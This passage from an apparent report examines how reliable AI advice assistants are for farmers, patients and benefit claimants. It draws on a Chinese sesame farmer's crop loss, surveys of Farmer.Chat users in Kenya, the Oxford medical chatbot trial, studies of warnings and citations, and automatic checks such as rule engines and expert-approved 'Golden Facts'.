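Fifty good answers therefore only just rule out an error rate of 6 percent, by the usual statistical standard. This holds only if Wu would have recognised a bad answer. If he had fertilised a week late on the app's advice and lost 5 percent of his yield, he would probably have blamed the weather. Questions about timing are also presumably easier than a request for a four-chemical mixture on a minor crop, so he could infer little about how the app would handle such a request from its good answers about timing.

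Wu had never noticed the small print at the top of the conversation, which warned that AI answers could be wrong and told users to check them. He said that one sentence of caution with the plan would have prevented the loss. He may be right, but a farmer can't tell which answers are dangerous from a warning attached to all of them. An instruction to spray one mu and wait two days would have been more useful. Diario UNO's *Perdió 25 hectáreas de cultivos en agricultura* gives Wu's estimate of his loss as about 150,000 yuan, or 1,000 yuan per mu, so a test on one mu would have cost him about 1,000 yuan.

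The story comes from Chinese-language press reports, and much of the English coverage relies on translations of them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*, which worked from a machine-translated Taiwanese article, calls fomesafen "flusulfasulfaether" and emamectin benzoate "methyl salt". IBTimes UK's *China Farmer Reportedly Loses Nearly 25 Acres of Sesame* calls fomesafen "flufenazate". Farmers trying to avoid the same mistake would not find these names on a label. Diario UNO uses the standard names, but its headline gives the area as 25 hectares instead of 25 acres. It also notes that no independent investigation has shown that fomesafen alone destroyed the crop. The reports don't name the app, so outsiders can't ask it Wu's question to check whether it repeats the answer.

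### What a farmer stands to lose

An appeal cannot restore a crop lost to bad advice. The farmer can buy more seed and sow again if there is still time. Otherwise she has to wait for the next season, and she still owes whatever she borrowed for seed and fertiliser. The wrong pesticide can also poison the person spraying it, drift onto a neighbour's field or leave residues on food.

Most bad advice probably does less noticeable damage. A farmer whose maize is yellow from lack of nitrogen might buy a fungicide because the assistant diagnosed a disease. She wastes her money and misses the weeks when fertiliser would have helped. Losses like these don't make the news, and the farmer may never trace them to the advice.

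### Lessons from five assistants in Kenya and India

Between late 2023 and early 2025, teams in the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) Initiative built the five assistants that Collis and colleagues describe. The Gates Foundation funded the initiative, and the German development agency GIZ ran it. Most of the assistants had to handle speech because many small farmers have basic phones or don't read easily. Handling speech adds steps to the chain described earlier in this report.

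In the paper's example, a farmer in Kenya's Embu County phones and asks in Swahili when to plant her beans. A speech recogniser turns her question into text, and a translation model translates it into English. Software identifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, and requests a forecast. An LLM finds the planting advice in the document collection and writes a reply. The translation model turns the reply into Swahili, and a speech model reads it to her five to eight seconds after she asked.

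Errors can occur before the question reaches the LLM. Hindi-speaking farmers may pronounce "mushroom" as "mushraum", which one system transcribed as "machchharon". The translator turned that into "mosquitoes", so the search returned passages on the wrong subject. Farmers also spell the word for paddy rice as "dhaan" or "dhan", and good translation models sometimes translate it as a word for money. A mushroom grower who hears about mosquitoes will know something has gone wrong, but she would be much less likely to notice if the system confused two similar pests.

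A voice assistant can be unreliable even if each of its models works well on its own. Partners collected 275 hours of speech in Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, from more than 500 farmers and trained the best Gikuyu speech recogniser then available. But when they passed its output to translation models, much of the meaning was lost, probably because Gikuyu has no standard spelling and models that mark its vowels differently produce different translations. Developers therefore need to test the whole process in each language, from spoken question to spoken answer, which is more work than testing each model separately.

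The documents took even more work. Most teams used dozens of sources, and some more than 100, typically manuals from research institutes and government agencies. No central list exists, so each team had to find the material, negotiate access and have qualified staff check it for errors and outdated advice. Much of the best material was only in English, and some of it left out important local crops. A spraying guide can become dangerous the day a regulator withdraws a product, and Collis and colleagues found that teams had to maintain their documents continually.

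Correct advice can also be impossible to follow. In a survey of more than 800 farmers who used the five assistants, half of those who hadn't applied the advice said they couldn't get or afford the inputs. A third of all the farmers surveyed said the information wasn't entirely easy to understand.

### Farmer.Chat and what its users report

The best-known of these assistants is Farmer.Chat, made by Digital Green, a non-profit that used to make training videos for farmers. It began on the messaging service Telegram and moved to its own Android app because many rural users found pictures easier than typing. Farmers can now ask questions by text, voice or photograph and get local weather forecasts. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* reports nearly 600,000 users in 120 countries and support for 14 languages. In Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services insights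 from FarmerChat in India and Kenya*, Digital Green's communications director puts the number at more than a million farmers. Neither figure shows how many people use the app regularly.

60 Decibels, a research company that surveys customers by phone, interviewed 450 Kenyan users of the Farmer.Chat app in July and August 2025 for its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). Of those interviewed, 94 percent said the app had answered their questions completely, 70 percent said they had applied some of its advice in the past 30 days, and 78 percent said their latest season was "much better" because of it.

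These are opinions, and the survey did not check them against harvests or an agronomist's view of the advice. Farmers can judge whether an answer was clear, but they often can't tell whether it was correct, so the eight people (2 percent) who mentioned inaccurate information as a problem should not be read as an error rate. The question about the season also has no comparison group, and if the rains were good in 2025, farmers without the app would have had a better season too. Just over half of those interviewed had a university or polytechnic education, so the results may not hold for farmers with less schooling.

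One part of the survey covered farmers' actions as well as their opinions. Digital Green supplied each farmer's last three questions and the app's replies. The interviewer saw only the questions and asked the farmer what she had done as a result. 60 Decibels then compared her account with the app's replies.

| What happened after the app replied | Farmers |
|---|---|
| Took an action or decision | 282 |
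| – which matched the advice completely | 39% of the 282 |
| – which matched it partly | 41% of the 282 |
| – which did not match it | 20% of the 282 |

Roughly 110 of the 450 farmers, about a quarter, reported doing exactly what the app had recommended. In one mismatch, the app had recommended raising black soldier flies and the farmer said he had bought pesticides. This method is clever, and other studies of assistants could copy it. But it measures whether farmers follow the advice, not whether the advice is right, so Wu's use of the spraying plan would have counted as a complete match.

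Errors could also spread beyond the app's users. In the survey, nearly four in five users had passed on the app's advice in the past month, and 35 percent of those had told more than ten people. People who hear the advice secondhand don't see the small print and can't ask the app a follow-up question. If users pass on an error in a popular answer, it may therefore affect several times as many people as asked the question.

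Digital Green calls 60 Decibels' 2025 research an "impact study" in *Cultivating the Future*, its announcement about working with OpenAI, and says the results show that its approach is working. The Kenyan survey shows that users value the app and often act on its advice, but it would take a trial with a comparison group to find out whether they grow more as a result.

### How researchers test farm advice

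To measure accuracy, the AIEP teams and agronomists in Kenya and India compiled 114 questions in English. Some came from the agronomists, and others were common among the 28,896 questions that users had asked the five assistants. The agronomists wrote a reference answer to each question, then rated several LLMs' answers on factual correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and whether a farmer could act on them.

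They rated all the models very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. This is encouraging, and it suggests that for common questions in English the choice of model matters less than one might expect. But a test of this size can easily miss rare disasters. If a model gave a ruinous answer to one question in 50, the chance that it would give none in 114 questions is

0.98^114 ≈ 0.10

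The test also skipped speech recognition and translation, which had caused a lot of trouble in the field. The agronomists had difficulty writing questions with a single right answer, because so much depends on the plot. A question that leaves out the previous crop and the soil has several defensible answers, but one that includes them doesn't test whether the model would ask for them.

Farming advice is also hard to mark. Automatic scores that count words shared with a reference answer agreed poorly with the agronomists' ratings, because there are many good ways to explain, for example, how to plant beans. An LLM judge gave similar ratings to the agronomists on average, but its ratings of individual answers correlated only weakly to moderately with theirs. Collis and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can replace experts for a broad assessment but not for detecting finer differences between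 models. They also wrote multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark but unlike the questions farmers would ask.

Digital Green is building a larger set from more than 2.2 million farmers' queries. Reviewers from several disciplines check every answer, and by April 2025 they had finished 5,000 question-and-answer pairs for Bihar in English and Hindi. *Beyond the model*, by Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues, lists other benchmarks, including AgriBench, AgREASON and AgXQA. These use different data and criteria, so their scores can't be compared.

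Kpodo and colleagues want developers to test the whole service and the way people run it, as well as the model. In one app, for example, farmers tapped the words beside the buttons instead of the buttons and had trouble finding the language setting. Even if a model scored perfectly on all of these benchmarks, a farmer using that app could get her answer in a language she doesn't read.

### Does the advice raise yields?

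Three registered randomised trials should provide better evidence. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* covers 600 villages in Kenya's Nakuru County and will measure how access to Farmer.Chat affects farmers' knowledge, practices, yields and household income. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers 317 villages in the Oromia region. Its main outcomes include farm productivity, and its intervention runs until the end of 2027. These two trials assign whole villages at random, which makes sense because farmers freely share the app's advice. If neighbours were in different groups, this sharing would make the effect look smaller than it was.

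The third trial, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, will measure fertiliser use, yield and gross margin in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria. All the farmers have access to the AI tool, so the trial will probably reveal more about how to present advice than about whether an AI tool is better than none.

Until results from these trials are available, the nearest evidence comes from older digital services. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested one on a large scale in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, randomising its rollout among 13,675 rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha and measuring the effect on agricultural outcomes. A Devex opinion piece, *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, counts more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries and cites a meta-analysis in which such services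 raised yields overall, though some early services had little effect.

These results make it more likely that AI advice can help, but they can't be assumed to apply to chatbots, whose answers usually aren't checked by a person. Services that send text messages or recorded advice usually have an agronomist approve the wording before thousands of farmers receive it, so the older trials are mostly evidence about checked advice.

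Simulation is quicker than a trial. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) uses a computer model of crop growth to compare AI advice on maize with the region's standard recommendations. It covers 11 monsoon seasons, from 2015 to 2025, in two regions of South Asia, one irrigated and one dependent on rain. The advice may draw only on data that would have been available on the day. Researchers can run the same season twice, which is impossible in a real field. But a simulated crop gets exactly the treatment the researchers specify, whereas only about a quarter of the Kenyan users reported following the app's advice in full.

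Even a good trial may reveal little about cases like Wu's. Suppose 999 farmers in 1,000 gain 5 percent from an assistant and one loses everything. The average gain is

(999 × 5 − 100) / 1,000 ≈ 4.9 percent

Judged by average yield, the assistant would be a success. The farmer who lost her crop would hardly change the average, and if such losses happen to one user in 10,000, a trial might not include any. So developers need a way to collect reports of serious losses as well as data on average yields.

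Another option is to have a person check the advice. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a system in Ghana in which extension officers verify the AI's drafts. In a survey of 36 farmers, most estimated that the system had saved most of their crop, and they strongly agreed that knowing an officer had verified the advice increased their trust. The opinions of 36 people are too little evidence for the paper to treat as proof that fully automated advice lacks credibility, and greater trust is useful only if the officers catch the AI's errors.

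### Questions about farm schemes

Farmers also ask assistants about subsidies, insurance and government payments. These questions resemble the benefit questions discussed earlier, but the answers can also depend on land records. India's PM-KISAN programme, for example, pays eligible landholding families 6,000 rupees a year in three instalments, and the government runs a chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, that answers questions about it. A tenant who farms someone else's land may not qualify. An assistant that leaves out the landholding condition would lead him to apply for money he can't get.

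Farmers often ask why a payment hasn't arrived. The farmer may not have completed an identity check, her land record may not match her application, or her bank account may not be linked to her identity number. An assistant that works only from official documents can list these possibilities but can't tell her which one applies, because that information is in her personal record. If it picks one anyway, she may lose a day's wages travelling to the bank when the fault lies with the land office. The assistant needs secure access to her record to identify the cause, and a wrong or outdated entry there can then lead to a wrong answer.

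Wrong advice about a scheme can also lead a farmer to make a bad decision about her crop. Farmers often need a subsidy to afford hybrid seed or the recommended fertiliser. If an assistant wrongly tells a farmer that she qualifies, she may buy the seed on credit and then have no money left for the fertiliser it needs. She could end the season in debt even if the planting advice was sound.

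## How people use the advice they get

People can also make a bad decision after getting a correct answer. A carer may read "£204 a week after deductions" and compare it with her pay before tax. A woman with diabetes may act on the first line of an answer, which tells her to see a doctor today, and miss the later instruction to go to an emergency department if her ketone reading is high.

So an assistant's accuracy doesn't settle how well its users decide. Roughly,

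share of bad decisions = e × a + (1 − e) × m

As before, e is the share of answers that are wrong and a is the share of those that people act on. The new term, m, is the share of right answers that people ignore, misread or misapply. In an invented example, 10 percent of answers are wrong, people act on 70 percent of those, and they misuse 20 percent of the right ones. Bad decisions follow 25 percent of answers, made up of 7 percent that are wrong and acted on and 18 percent that are right but misused. A model that was never wrong would reduce the total only to 20 percent, because people would still misuse that share of right answers.

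### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared models working alone with people using them. Each of the 1,298 UK adults in the trial read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do from five options, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

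Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. Participants had to name at least one of these conditions to be marked correct.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions directly.

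| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | no significant difference from people using the models |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming the condition than people without one, and no better at choosing what to do. The reported odds of naming the condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among the chatbot users, and the 48 percent is calculated from those odds.

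Choosing the right action matters more than identifying the illness, because someone can rightly call an ambulance without knowing what the illness is. GPT-4o chose the right action 64.7 percent of the time and Llama 3 only 48.8 percent, so even a user who copied the model's choice would often have been wrong. People in all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

The participants were also role-playing, and were paid £2.25 each. Someone who is really in pain might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to do so.

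### How the conversations failed

Information got lost in both directions between users and the assistant. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7 percent of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 65.7 percent of its conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5 percent of those participants' final answers included one. So in at least 47 percent of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, the user left it out of the final answer, which is a case of under-reliance (ignoring an assistant when it is right). The results for the other two models were similar.

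The first of these drops probably exaggerates how much the participants left out, because the researchers asked the models directly for a list of conditions, while a participant may only have asked what to do about a headache.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in just seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

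The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong suggestions when the user gave more details. Two others focused on a single unimportant term in the message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". Another recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number, though the participants were in the UK.

Small differences in how people described their symptoms could change the advice. Two people described the headache from the cinema to GPT-4o, both mentioning a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care, which was the right advice for a bleed around the brain. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about.

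The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Two users seemed to judge the advice by how it was delivered, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But another user noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

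Standard tests did not predict these results. The researchers picked 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80 percent on them while fewer than 20 percent of its users answered correctly. When an LLM played the patient in place of the participants, it chose the right action 57.3 percent of the time, but its success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to that of real people. This is another reason to doubt that real people gain as much from follow-up questions as the simulated client did in Vals AI's food-assistance test.

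### Would newer models do better?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were in common use when the trial ran, from August to October 2024, but are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether their users would benefit. A model that prompted users for the location of their pain before answering might recover many of the missing facts, but users could still disregard its correct suggestions.

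No published study appears to have repeated the trial with members of the public and the models of 2026. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested newer models on triage, but without human participants. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, concludes in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports her conclusion for the models it tested, but doesn't show whether it holds for newer ones.

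*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analyses 15,555 real health conversations with ChatGPT from four countries in the Global South, including India and Nigeria. Between 33 and 48 percent of the exchanges about symptoms, conditions and care were rated high-risk, compared with 8 to 12 percent of those about general health information. In all four countries the high-risk share rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have brought more serious questions to the newer models, so the rise doesn't prove that the models got worse, but it gives no sign that the problem had faded by GPT-5.1.

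### Do warnings change what people do?

Many assistants display a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of that warning with 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read a message, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the other diagnosis. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for students who didn't.

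The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Within its margin of error, the warning could have more than halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice little weight to begin with, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. A patient with no medical training might react differently.

Fuller warnings lower the trust people say they have in LLMs. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants a series of cards about the risks of LLMs, while a comparison group saw only a generic disclaimer. The cards lowered reported trust in LLMs for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and cards specifically about health lowered it further.

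But the cards did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on an LLM. Confidence rose among participants who knew more about AI and fell among those who least enjoy analytical thinking. Without the cards, the people who understood LLMs least had reported the most trust and confidence. Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, so their experiment doesn't show whether the cards would improve anyone's decisions. Each card also stayed on screen for five seconds before participants were asked how important the risk was, and few companies would require this of their customers.

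Lower trust helps only if people get better at telling wrong answers from right ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the experiments and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it describes, with 400 people, a permanent disclaimer and two other measures reduced over-reliance (following an assistant when it is wrong) in at least some versions, but they generally did not help people judge which answers to follow. A claimant who distrusts every answer equally may miss a benefit that the assistant correctly told her to claim.

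Warnings about particular weaknesses look more promising. In another experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people spotted more errors after reading where an AI system tended to fail. A benefits assistant might warn that it often misses pension deductions and ask whether the user pays into a pension, and the carer in the running example could act on that warning.

### Do people open the links?

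A link to the source lets people check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from a fictional assistant, and half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation, three links, both or neither.

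| What the assistant gave | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Links to sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, while explanations raised agreement with both. Chatbots that cite sources usually explain their answers too, and when people saw both links and explanations, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone.

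Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. People who clicked still got nearly two-thirds of these questions wrong, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

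Links can also reassure people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations reported less trust.

Checking seems to be even rarer outside such experiments. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that only 1 percent of visits to Google result pages with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source the summary cited. Many of those searches presumably needed no checking, and a person asking about a medicine may take more care. But in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students clicked on few of the references even when told to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The share of references they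 clicked on was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12 percent. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5.

Suppose that 100 people get a wrong answer, 10 of them open the link to the official source, and 5 of those notice the error. The link has not helped the other 95. An assistant could instead quote the official sentence next to its own, so that users can compare the two without leaving the page. Blanchard and colleagues find that features that make checking easier have more reliable effects. However, a quotation can still leave out an exception that applies to the user.

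### Why good answers build too much trust

People usually decide how far to trust an assistant from how it has done so far, as the sesame farmer in Chuzhou did. Errors they don't notice then count as good answers. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time and a user notices one error in five. The chance that she notices nothing wrong in 20 answers is

(1 − 0.10 × 0.20)^20 ≈ 0.67

The chance that all 20 were right is

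0.90^20 ≈ 0.12

About two-thirds of such users would therefore believe the assistant had a perfect record, and fewer than one in five of them would be right.

Even a perfect record may be a poor guide to whether the next answer will be right. Imagine two assistants that both answer 99 percent of questions about office opening hours correctly. On pension deductions, one is right 95 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. A carer who asks either of them 20 questions about opening hours has an 82 percent chance of getting 20 correct answers. She can't tell from those answers which assistant she has, but she will probably trust it more when she asks about her pension.

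Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether the advice helped them. In the Oxford trial, participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, although GPT-4o had not helped them make better choices. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing a car in which people enjoyed searching with an LLM more than with a search engine, even when they made less accurate decisions.

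### Farmers testing Farmer.Chat

The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) and Digital Green are testing Farmer.Chat with farmers in India and Kenya from 2025 to 2027. Researchers watch farmers and extension agents use the app in the field and note where they get confused. They also hold workshops, survey users about trust and study the app's logs to see who comes back and what they ask next. Reviewers judge whether the answers are technically correct and whether a small farmer could afford to follow them.

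Rural 21 described the partners' preliminary observations when they had not yet published official results. Farmers engaged most with advice that accounted for their crop's growth stage, the local weather and the inputs they could buy. They trusted the app more when its advice matched their own experience and what other advisory services had told them. Some were sceptical at first but came to trust it after repeated good experiences.

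Comparing an app's advice with experience is sensible and will catch some bad answers. But it works best on subjects a farmer already knows, where she needs the app least. When she asks about a new pest or an unfamiliar chemical, she has no experience to compare the answer with. The comparison can also lead her to reject good advice when the app correctly tells her to stop doing something she has done for years.

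Voice was particularly important for farmers with less schooling. Women found it easier to start using the app when the first steps were simple and other users helped them. These findings show how to get more people using the app, but not whether those people can tell when it is wrong.

### Checking an answer without reading it

Voice lets people who can't read use an assistant, but it also removes most of the checks described above. A farmer who hears a dose once can't glance back at it, and she may not remember whether it was 20 mL per tank or per hectare. If she can't read, a warning in small print or a link to a manual doesn't help her.

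Translation creates a similar problem for people who read well. If a Gikuyu speaker gets advice based on an English manual, a link to the manual helps her only if she reads English. Otherwise, she can't tell whether a strange instruction came from the manual, the model or the translator.

Many people with these difficulties have nobody else to ask. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* points out that where clinicians are scarce, a chatbot's advice is more likely to replace professional care than to add to it. In each of the four countries, more than half of the users received at least one high-risk response. A patient in Oxford who doubts an answer can phone a pharmacist, but someone a day's travel from the nearest clinic may have to choose between acting on it and doing nothing.

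Designers can help people who cannot read to check some of the advice they get. A voice assistant could repeat the dose, let the farmer replay the answer and ask her to say the instructions back. It could also text her the names of the product and the crop to show to a neighbour who can read, or to the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper may know that the product kills sesame, but he also earns money by selling it.

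## Automatic checks on an answer before it is sent

Users can catch few wrong answers themselves, so developers try to catch them with software before the assistant sends them. An automatic check applies a test to an input, such as the draft answer or the facts in the user's question, and the result determines whether the assistant sends the answer. Every test will miss some kind of error, however well it runs.

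| Check | Input | Test | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | Facts from the user's message | Do the facts satisfy the written rule? | Eligible or not, or an amount | Wrongly extracted facts |
| Verified facts | Statements in the draft | Do they match facts that experts approved? | Match, no match or contradiction | Subjects the experts haven't covered |
| Claim and citation check | The draft and the retrieved passages | Do the passages support each claim? | A list of unsupported claims | Conditions the draft leaves out |
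| Second model as judge | The question and the draft | Does the answer look right and safe? | A score, or pass or fail | Errors the judge would make too |
| Database lookup | Names of medicines, or of a product and a crop | Does the database list the combination? | Listed or not listed | Unfamiliar names and missing entries |

### Letting code decide

A developer can give an assistant a benefit rule in two ways, which *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls policy-as-prompt and policy-as-code. With policy-as-prompt, the developer puts the text of the rule in the prompt and the model applies it. With policy-as-code, a program applies the rule and the model only supplies the facts.

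*PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built for peer providers, people who draw on their own experience of mental illness or addiction to help others, at an organisation in New Jersey. The provider describes a client's situation, and GPT-4 extracts details such as age, monthly income and total savings. Formulas in code then assess whether the client is likely to qualify for each benefit. The researchers wrote these formulas by hand from government websites and can edit them when a limit changes.

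GPT-4 then writes the reply, using the formulas' results and the output of three other modules. Because the model handles the answer after the code runs as well as before, it could misreport a correct result. Printing the code's result separately from the model's text would prevent that. The paper's main comparisons cover the services, goals and follow-up questions that PeerCoPilot suggests, so they don't measure how often its benefit assessments are right.

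### A worked income test

Most households applying for SNAP must pass a test of gross income, which USDA, the US Department of Agriculture, defines as total non-excluded income before any deductions. Keller, in *Food stamp households of four in the 48 states and Washington, D.C*, gives the monthly limits from October 2026 as $2,960 for three people and $3,575 for four. Some states use higher limits. In code, the test is a single comparison:

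pass if gross monthly income ≤ limit for the household's size

Suppose a woman in a state with the standard limits writes that she earns $3,200 a month before tax and lives with her two children and her brother, who is out of work. If they all buy and cook their food together, they count as a household of four, and her income is below the $3,575 limit.

Her net income must also be within the limit for four people, which USDA (2026) sets at $2,750. After deductions of 20 percent of her earnings and a standard $229, it is $2,331. SNAP pays four people up to $1,023 a month, minus 30 percent of net income, so she would get about $324 even without a deduction for rent.

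Suppose the model leaves out the brother and records a household of three. The code compares $3,200 with $2,960 and correctly reports that a household of three would not qualify. The assistant then tells the woman she does not qualify, and she loses nearly $3,900 a year.

A wrong fact can also make an ineligible person appear eligible. If an applicant gets $1,700 every two weeks, the model may double it to $3,400 a month, which is under the income limit. But she is paid 26 times a year, so her income averages about $3,683 a month, which is over the limit.

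One remedy is to let the model mark a fact as unknown and have the code try each plausible value. At an income of $3,200 a month, the result depends on whether the household has three people or four, so the assistant must ask whether the brother shares their food. At $2,500, she passes the gross income test either way. The assistant can also show the user the facts it has extracted and ask her to correct them. Extraction was also the main obstacle for the painkiller rule engine described earlier.

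### Using a model to write the rules

Writing rules by hand for every state is slow. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments that a Georgetown University team ran between June 2024 and February 2025 to test whether LLMs could help. The experiments covered SNAP and Medicaid in seven states and mostly used GPT-4o, now an old model.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked chatbots and GPT-4o about eligibility without giving them policy documents. The answers averaged about 3 out of 5 for completeness. They then gave GPT-4o the states' policy manuals through a retrieval (RAG) system. Its SNAP answers scored 4.2 to 4.8 for accuracy, depending on the state, but only 1.7 to 3.2 for completeness. When asked who is eligible for SNAP in Georgia, it began with people aged 53 to 59, apparently because the search had fetched a passage about work requirements.

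Another experiment gave GPT-4o a template of SNAP rules and asked it to fill in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory, it got no income or asset limits right in any state. With passages from the manuals, it filled in all but a few categories correctly, with exceptions such as deductions in Pennsylvania. The document collection didn't give the length of Georgia's certification period (the time before a household must renew), and the model filled in a wrong value instead of leaving the space blank.

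In the last experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a complete program that decides whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. They gave it the relevant policy text and tried three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Short instructions | The program could crash because it used an answer about school that it had never asked for |
| Detailed instructions in eight steps | The program ran and was partly correct, but its limits were written into the code, which makes them harder to update |
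| Separate requests for a summary, an outline and then code | The program did not run |

In the third design, errors built up from step to step. The summary included the requirement that people aged 51 to 59 register, but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The outline then exempted every carer, regardless of whom they cared for.

A program that runs but lacks an exemption is more dangerous than one that crashes, because someone will notice the crash, while the running program will give the same wrong answer to everyone the exemption covers. Newer models write much better code than GPT-4o, but good code can't restore an exemption that an earlier step has lost. Digital Government Hub recommends human review and notes that the team had no test cases written by policy experts.

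In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe a newer system from their company, Aethis. An LLM drafts the rules from official sources, and a solver applies them. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true. The system is meant for nested exceptions, where a condition has an exception and something else can override that exception.

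The company tested it on 225 scenarios from UK immigration rules, an invented law on spacecraft and an invented insurance policy. The solver matched the expected answer every time, but the expected answers came from the same formal rules, so the result can't show that those rules match the law. A test on 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside set of legal reasoning tasks, is better evidence. The system was more accurate than each of three leading models, by up to 41 percentage points on some tasks. The company has an interest in these results, so an independent repeat would be useful.

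Simpson and colleagues argue that such a system moves the uncertainty from each answer to the writing of the rules. This is probably the best reason to use one. An expert can read one rule and try it on 50 difficult cases, but she can't read 100,000 answers. In the company's immigration pilot, solicitors still make the decisions.

Encoded rules can also check decisions made by a person or another system. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes this for welfare decisions, and warns that encoded rules that don't match the law could harm the people affected.

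### Facts that experts have approved

Crop advice is harder to reduce to a formula. Digital Green has tried to improve the facts in Farmer.Chat's answers separately from the wording. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) began with 11,966 questions from farmers in Bihar. Agricultural experts corrected an AI's answers to these questions, adding details such as locally approved pesticides, and excluded answers that recommended banned products or left out required safety instructions.

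Software then split the corrected answers into 110,723 "Golden Facts", each meant to be a single instruction a farmer could follow, such as applying a first dose of 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice. Where two facts seriously conflicted, experts reviewed them again.

Digital Green trains a model on the Golden Facts, and the model answers a farmer's question with a plain list of facts, without looking them up. Another model, the "stitching layer", turns the list into a friendly reply with safety precautions. Developers instruct it not to change the agronomy. Separating the two steps lets developers inspect the facts before the wording obscures them. Training on Golden Facts improves the draft but does not check it, so the model can still produce a "fact" that no expert approved. Developers must also retrain the model when a rule changes, and Singh and colleagues warn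 that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance change within one to three years.

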